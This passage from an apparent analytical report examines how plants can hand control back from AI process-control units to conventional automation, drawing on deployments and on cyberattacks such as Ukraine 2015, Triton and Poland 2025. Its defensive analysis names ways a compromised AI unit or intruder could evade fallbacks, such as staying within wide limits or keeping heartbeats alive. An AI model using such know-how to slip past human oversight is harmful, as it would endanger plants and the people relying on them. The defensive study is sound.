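In the first long test, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the unit ran for 840 hours without a manual takeover. Yokogawa (2022) announced this as a world first, based on its own market survey. Thirty-five days is a short period for estimating how often operators would need to take over. If takeovers happen at random, a true rate of up to about 31 a year is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence.

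The plant formally adopted the system after a field test of almost a year (Yokogawa, 2023). In 2026, an ENEOS manager said it had run for more than four years without model-related problems and had cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. These figures come from the plant and its supplier, which sponsored the *Control Global* article, and no independent measurements appear to be public. The unit must have handed back control for the plant's regular maintenance shutdowns, but neither company has published the number of hand-backs or described how smoothly they went.

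Returning control to the DCS also creates more work on the column than it would on the heated tank. The column got an AI unit because neither ordinary loops nor the plant's advanced controllers could manage the two valves. Without the unit, an operator has to adjust them every 15 minutes, and staff who joined after 2022 may have had little practice at this.

During the 35-day test, operators telephoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They evidently let it keep running each time. The calls suggest that operators did not feel free to stop the unit without asking, at least at first. In an intrusion, such a call would use up part of the time budget. Tampering would also be harder to notice on a unit that already surprises people when it is working normally.

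A later deployment has wider authority. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents of the same type jointly control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. With the evaluation still under way, Yokogawa (2025) reported 10% to 15% lower use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases), about 5% lower power use and far fewer manual interventions. The agents connect to the existing control system so that its safety functions still apply, but the announcement doesn't describe how control returns to conventional automation. Engineers would also need to establish whether the remaining agents can safely continue after the plant disconnects one.

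### Cooling and heating systems

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cloud-based AI system in Google's data centres that read thousands of sensors every five minutes and sent commands to the cooling equipment. Google kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some of the possible energy savings. The local control system checked every command against its own limits. If the AI broke a safety constraint, control moved automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI control at any time and return to the site's conventional rules.

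Google reported average energy savings of about 30% but didn't say how often any of this happened. Several of its eight safety mechanisms would be of little use after an intrusion. The AI estimated its own uncertainty and checked its commands against a list of constraints before sending them, but an intruder in the cloud system could change both steps. The check at the data centre would still work, and operators could still exit AI control.

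(*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source establishes that it was more than predictive control. The distinction makes no difference to how operators would disconnect it.)

The most frequent known handovers took place in two commercial buildings. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a related AI on the cooling plant of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Trane's building-control system normally ran the equipment by fixed rules. Working with Trane, the team modified the system so that it could switch safely between those rules and the AI's recommendations. They alternated control daily to compare the two under similar weather.

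Each building therefore changed controllers about once a day during those periods, as part of normal operation. Energy use under AI control was about 9% lower at the university and 13% lower at the other site. Luo and colleagues designed the trial to measure savings, but daily alternation would also suit operators who want to keep the switch and backup controller in working order. The plant would lose part of the AI unit's savings on backup days, so it would lose less with the occasional training shift suggested earlier.

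A research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt has an AI unit that controls two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a heat store. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI unit's commands overwrite those of a rule-based controller in the PLC every three minutes. The local logic for pumps and valves stays active throughout. If the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank leaves its permitted range, the rule-based controller takes over until the temperature is back in range, and then the AI resumes.

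Like the rover's, this automatic return would not suit a compromised unit. The limits are also wide. During production they are 45 and 85 °C, while the target supply temperature is 70 °C, so an intruder could let the middle of the tank cool to 50 °C without triggering the fallback. Lademann and colleagues report that the unit ran stably but performed significantly worse than in simulation. They are academics writing about a research site, and they are more candid about disappointing results than the suppliers are in their announcements.

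### Shedding: a routine that predates AI

Refineries have been switching control from optimisers back to ordinary loops for decades. Many use advanced process control (APC), in which a program uses a mathematical model of the unit to calculate setpoints for dozens of these loops. When the program stops working or an operator turns it off, each loop "sheds", meaning that it drops to a simpler mode and keeps running without the program.

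On the heated tank, it might work as follows. The temperature controller is in a remote mode and accepts a new setpoint from the APC program every minute. A timer in the controller restarts with each message. If three minutes pass without one, the controller sheds to automatic mode, where it takes its setpoint from the operator. Engineers choose in advance what happens next:

- The loop can keep the last setpoint it received, return to a stored one, or go to manual with the valve held still.
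- It can return to remote mode by itself when messages resume, or wait for an operator.

Shedding can also be partial. If one sensor fails, the APC program may drop the variables that depend on it and continue with the others. If an essential sensor fails, the whole program sheds. Some refineries have an optimiser above the APC, and if it is lost, the APC keeps running towards the last targets it was given. The plant becomes less efficient with each layer it loses, but the lowest-level control loops keep running.

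An AI unit can use the same mechanism. Suppliers such as Imubit sell neural networks that optimise refinery units in closed loop by writing targets to the existing controllers. Their case studies report higher yields or throughput, usually without independent checks, and there is no known public record of how often these optimisers shed or what the process did afterwards. Plants do keep some of this information, because control engineers track an APC program's service factor, the share of time it is switched on. A service factor of 95% means the program is off for 438 hours a year. The service factor would be a useful record of hand-backs if it were combined with the number of interruptions and the size of the disturbance after each one.

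Like the heartbeat described earlier, routine shedding does not respond to an intruder who keeps sending messages. Keeping the last setpoint and returning automatically are also unsafe defaults after an intrusion. A plant could therefore add a separate shed command for suspected intrusions that loads a stored setpoint and blocks automatic return. This is an inference from how shedding works. The command would need little new equipment and would be familiar to operators who already turn off APC when they distrust it.

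### Ukraine and Saudi Arabia: intruders at the controls

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers remotely. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to a February 2016 alert from ICS-CERT, then the US government's response team for industrial control systems. The intruders also disabled communication devices at the substations, wiped computers and scheduled the backup power supplies of some servers to switch off.

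The staff stopped relying on remote control and sent crews to close the breakers by hand, which restored power within about six hours. Some operators had watched the mouse pointer move on its own, so they had little reason to suspect an ordinary fault. The control systems took much longer to recover, and two months later all three companies were still working under constraints.

The 2017 attack on the safety system of a Saudi plant was much harder to recognise. The malware, Triton, could reprogram the safety controllers. In an indictment unsealed in 2022, the US Department of Justice said the malware was meant to let the plant run unsafely while everything appeared normal. Instead it caused faults, and the safety system shut the plant down twice. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the response, later said that staff and the supplier had treated the first shutdown, in June, as an equipment problem.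 The investigation that found the intruders began after the second shutdown, in August.

Nobody disconnected anything in the first minutes of either shutdown. The safety controllers failed safe and stopped production, so the plant avoided physical harm. The owner does not appear to have published the cost. The misreading left the intruders in the network for about two more months. The safety controllers also had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed reprogramming. A hard-wired disconnection switch for an AI unit therefore needs regular inspection, because a selector left on "AI" during maintenance gives no protection.

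### Norsk Hydro and Colonial Pipeline: companies that cut themselves off

The Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro found ransomware spreading through its computers on 19 March 2019. It isolated its plants from the company network within hours and switched to manual operation wherever it could. According to the company's updates that week, its power plants ran normally and its smelters kept producing with more manual work. Output fell by about half in the business that presses aluminium into profiles, which depended more on computerised orders and production data.

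The BBC reported that retired workers came back to some plants to show colleagues how to run the lines without computers. Hydro put the cost at 550 to 650 million kroner (about $65 million to $75 million) for the first half of 2019, mostly from lost production in the profiles business.

Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from Texas to the eastern United States, shut down all 5,500 miles of its pipeline on 7 May 2021. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the US Senate that an employee found a ransom note on a business computer shortly before 5:00 in the morning. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and finished by 6:10. The company had no evidence that the intruders had reached the control systems, but it could not rule this out.

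Restarting took until 12 May. Meanwhile, staff ran some smaller lines manually for limited periods, and drivers in several states queued for petrol. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department recovered part of it. A year later, the US pipeline safety regulator proposed nearly $1 million in penalties and said that poor planning for a manual shutdown and restart had contributed to the national disruption.

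Hydro could disconnect its networks and keep operating at many sites because the control loops in its smelters and power plants did not depend on them. Colonial's staff acted just as quickly, but they did not trust the boundary between the business and control networks, so they shut down a pipeline that the attackers may not have reached. A plant that cannot show that its backup controller is separate from its AI unit's host would face the same choice about whether to shut down.

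### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snow and frost, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a large CHP plant and a manufacturer in Poland. CERT Polska, the national response team, described the attacks a month later in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

At the farms, the intruders damaged the devices that link each site to the regional grid operator. The operators could no longer see or control the sites, but the turbines and panels kept generating under local control. This was an easy test of isolation, because a wind farm can usually run for a while without instructions. CERT Polska notes that the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation.

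At the large CHP plant, which supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, the attackers tried to wipe the computers. Security software stopped the wiping program after it had started running on more than 100 machines. The investigators found suspicious activity dating back to March, nine months before anything visible happened.

Accounts differ on how close the attacks came to causing a blackout in Poland. A senior minister said they came "very close" to cutting power to almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska's analysis concluded that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the national grid at that time.

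A smaller CHP plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, is the most instructive case for a disconnection. At about 7:00 that morning, its steam turbine and water-treatment system stopped. Maintenance work was in progress, so the plant assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the event "for informational purposes only". CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and investigated anyway, for more than three months. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* confirmed that intruders had put the plant's PLCs into stop mode and locked them with a password.

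| Time on 29 December | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5:30 | Intruders become active in the plant's network |
| About 7:00 | The turbine and water treatment stop |
| About 7:30 | Staff begin restoring the controllers |
| About 10:10 | The intruders' last recorded activity |

The operators reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. But the intruders stayed in the network for more than two and a half hours after the restoration began, and the published account does not mention anyone cutting them off. They might have been able to stop the restored controllers again.

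The reset also deleted the controllers' logs, and the manufacturer confirmed that they could not be recovered. The disconnection sequence described earlier involves cutting the network connection and copying evidence before any reinstallation, and this plant did neither beforehand. Its choice is easy to defend, since the staff thought they were correcting a contractor's error, it was winter, and they may not have been able to copy the logs from a locked controller anyway. Cutting the network connection would have been the easier precaution, and it would not have delayed the restoration by much if the plant had prepared a place to disconnect.

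The intruders had entered through a private mobile network that grid operators use to reach wind farms and other sites. The network let unrelated devices contact one another, and one of the plant's own controllers was connected to it with its factory password unchanged. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) calls this the first known use of such a route in a real attack and says the same configuration was common in Poland and probably abroad. An AI unit whose supplier connects through a mobile modem could be exposed in the same way, and unplugging the unit's office network cable would leave that route open.

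### Isolation guidance from 2026

Official advice now asks plants to prepare for longer isolation than most of these companies experienced. CISA launched the CI Fortify initiative earlier in 2026. Plants should plan on the assumption that intruders already have a foothold in the control network and that telecommunications, internet and suppliers cannot be trusted, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. CISA also wants plants to be able to operate safely in isolation "for weeks to months" and to practise replacing systems or moving to manual operation in case isolation fails, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

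A plant whose AI unit depends on its supplier's cloud may lose the unit if the supplier is attacked. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* mentions a recent intrusion into the internal systems of Itron, whose technology serves water, gas and electricity companies in more than 100 countries.

The detailed joint guidance followed on 28 July 2026, when CISA (2026) announced it with the FBI and international partners. Its lead publisher is the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), part of the Australian Signals Directorate. The section on engineering designs covers the guidance's advice on staged isolation and network cuts. Before any isolation, owners should identify their most important customers, such as hospitals or military bases, and agree on a minimum service for them, for example in megawatts or in gallons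 of water a day. They can then work out the smallest set of systems that can deliver it.

An AI unit that saves steam would normally fall outside that set, which makes it easier to decide to disconnect it. The unit at Yokkaichi is a harder case, because the column needs either the unit or an operator at the valves. A plant in that position has to include the operator's time in its plan. At 96 rounds of adjustments a day, the operator would have to make about 2,900 rounds in a month without the unit.

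Some of the advice closely matches the attacks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says plants should treat any service from a telecommunications carrier as untrusted and potentially hostile. CERT Polska published its account of the private mobile network 11 days after that advice appeared. The Centre also says less critical networks should have no control over backup power supplies, which the intruders in Ukraine had used. It warns that in a widespread crisis many operators will compete for the same suppliers, fuel and incident responders. A supplier that has promised to help restore an AI unit within a day may then be unable to do so.

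In the SANS survey cited earlier, few respondents could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, far short of the goal of weeks to months. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an isolated plant can still use its own PLCs and control room. The 48-hour figure applies if isolation fails and those controllers stop too.

### Local control, manual work and rehearsal

| Case | Did local control keep running? | Could staff work manually? | Had they rehearsed it? |
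|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | No, the intruders opened the breakers | Yes, at the substations | Not reported |
| Saudi plant, 2017 | No, the safety system stopped the process | Not tested | Not reported |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Yes, at smelters and power plants | Yes, with large differences between plants | Not reported |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Not tried on the main lines | On some smaller lines, for a limited time | The regulator found the planning inadequate |
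| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Yes | Not needed to keep generating | Not reported |
| Smaller Polish CHP plant, 2025 | No, the intruders stopped the controllers | Staff restored the controllers instead | Not reported |

Production continued best where the intruders cut off or encrypted the systems above the local controllers and left the controllers alone. A plant that disconnected an AI unit would be in the same position, provided the intruder had not gone further than the unit's host. Where intruders reached the equipment that moves breakers or runs turbines, disconnection alone would not have been enough. Recovery then depended on crews who could go to the equipment, or on backups they could load.

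The last column has the weakest evidence, because official reports concentrate on how the intruders got in and rarely record whether staff had ever practised running without their networks. The good outcomes in Ukraine and at Hydro could owe as much to older equipment and experienced workers as to any plan. That advantage may shrink as plants modernise, and it would shrink faster if an AI unit took over routine adjustments.

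In Saudi Arabia and at the smaller Polish plant, people first blamed an equipment fault or a colleague, much as the operators in the simulator studies did. These mistakes did not make the first response worse, because the safety system or the operators had already dealt with the immediate problem. But they later gave the intruders extra time in one case and led to lost evidence in the other. CERT Polska concludes that companies should report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. Similarly, a plant with an AI unit could tell its security staff about every unexplained shed or hand-back, including those the operators have attributed to a bad sensor.

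### A selected sample

None of these intrusions is known to have involved an AI unit. The only sign of AI in the Polish investigation was on the attackers' side. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote part of one of the data-wiping scripts. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence about the risk, because few AI units have had the authority to write to a process, and for only a few years. If 100 plants had each run such a unit for three years without a confirmed compromise, the rate could still be as high as about 1% per plant per year, at 95% confidence. If only one compromise in ten became public, the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

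Public cases also over-represent obvious attacks, such as those that cause blackouts, leave ransom notes or stop turbines. The incident at the smaller Polish plant would probably still be attributed to a contractor's mistake if the other attacks had not happened on the same day. A compromised AI unit that moved a setpoint by a fraction of a degree would be even harder to notice. Engineers might conclude that the model had drifted, retrain it and overwrite the evidence. Public reports of deployments, by contrast, over-represent successes, because suppliers announce the AI controllers that work and have no reason to publicise the ones that operators switched off.
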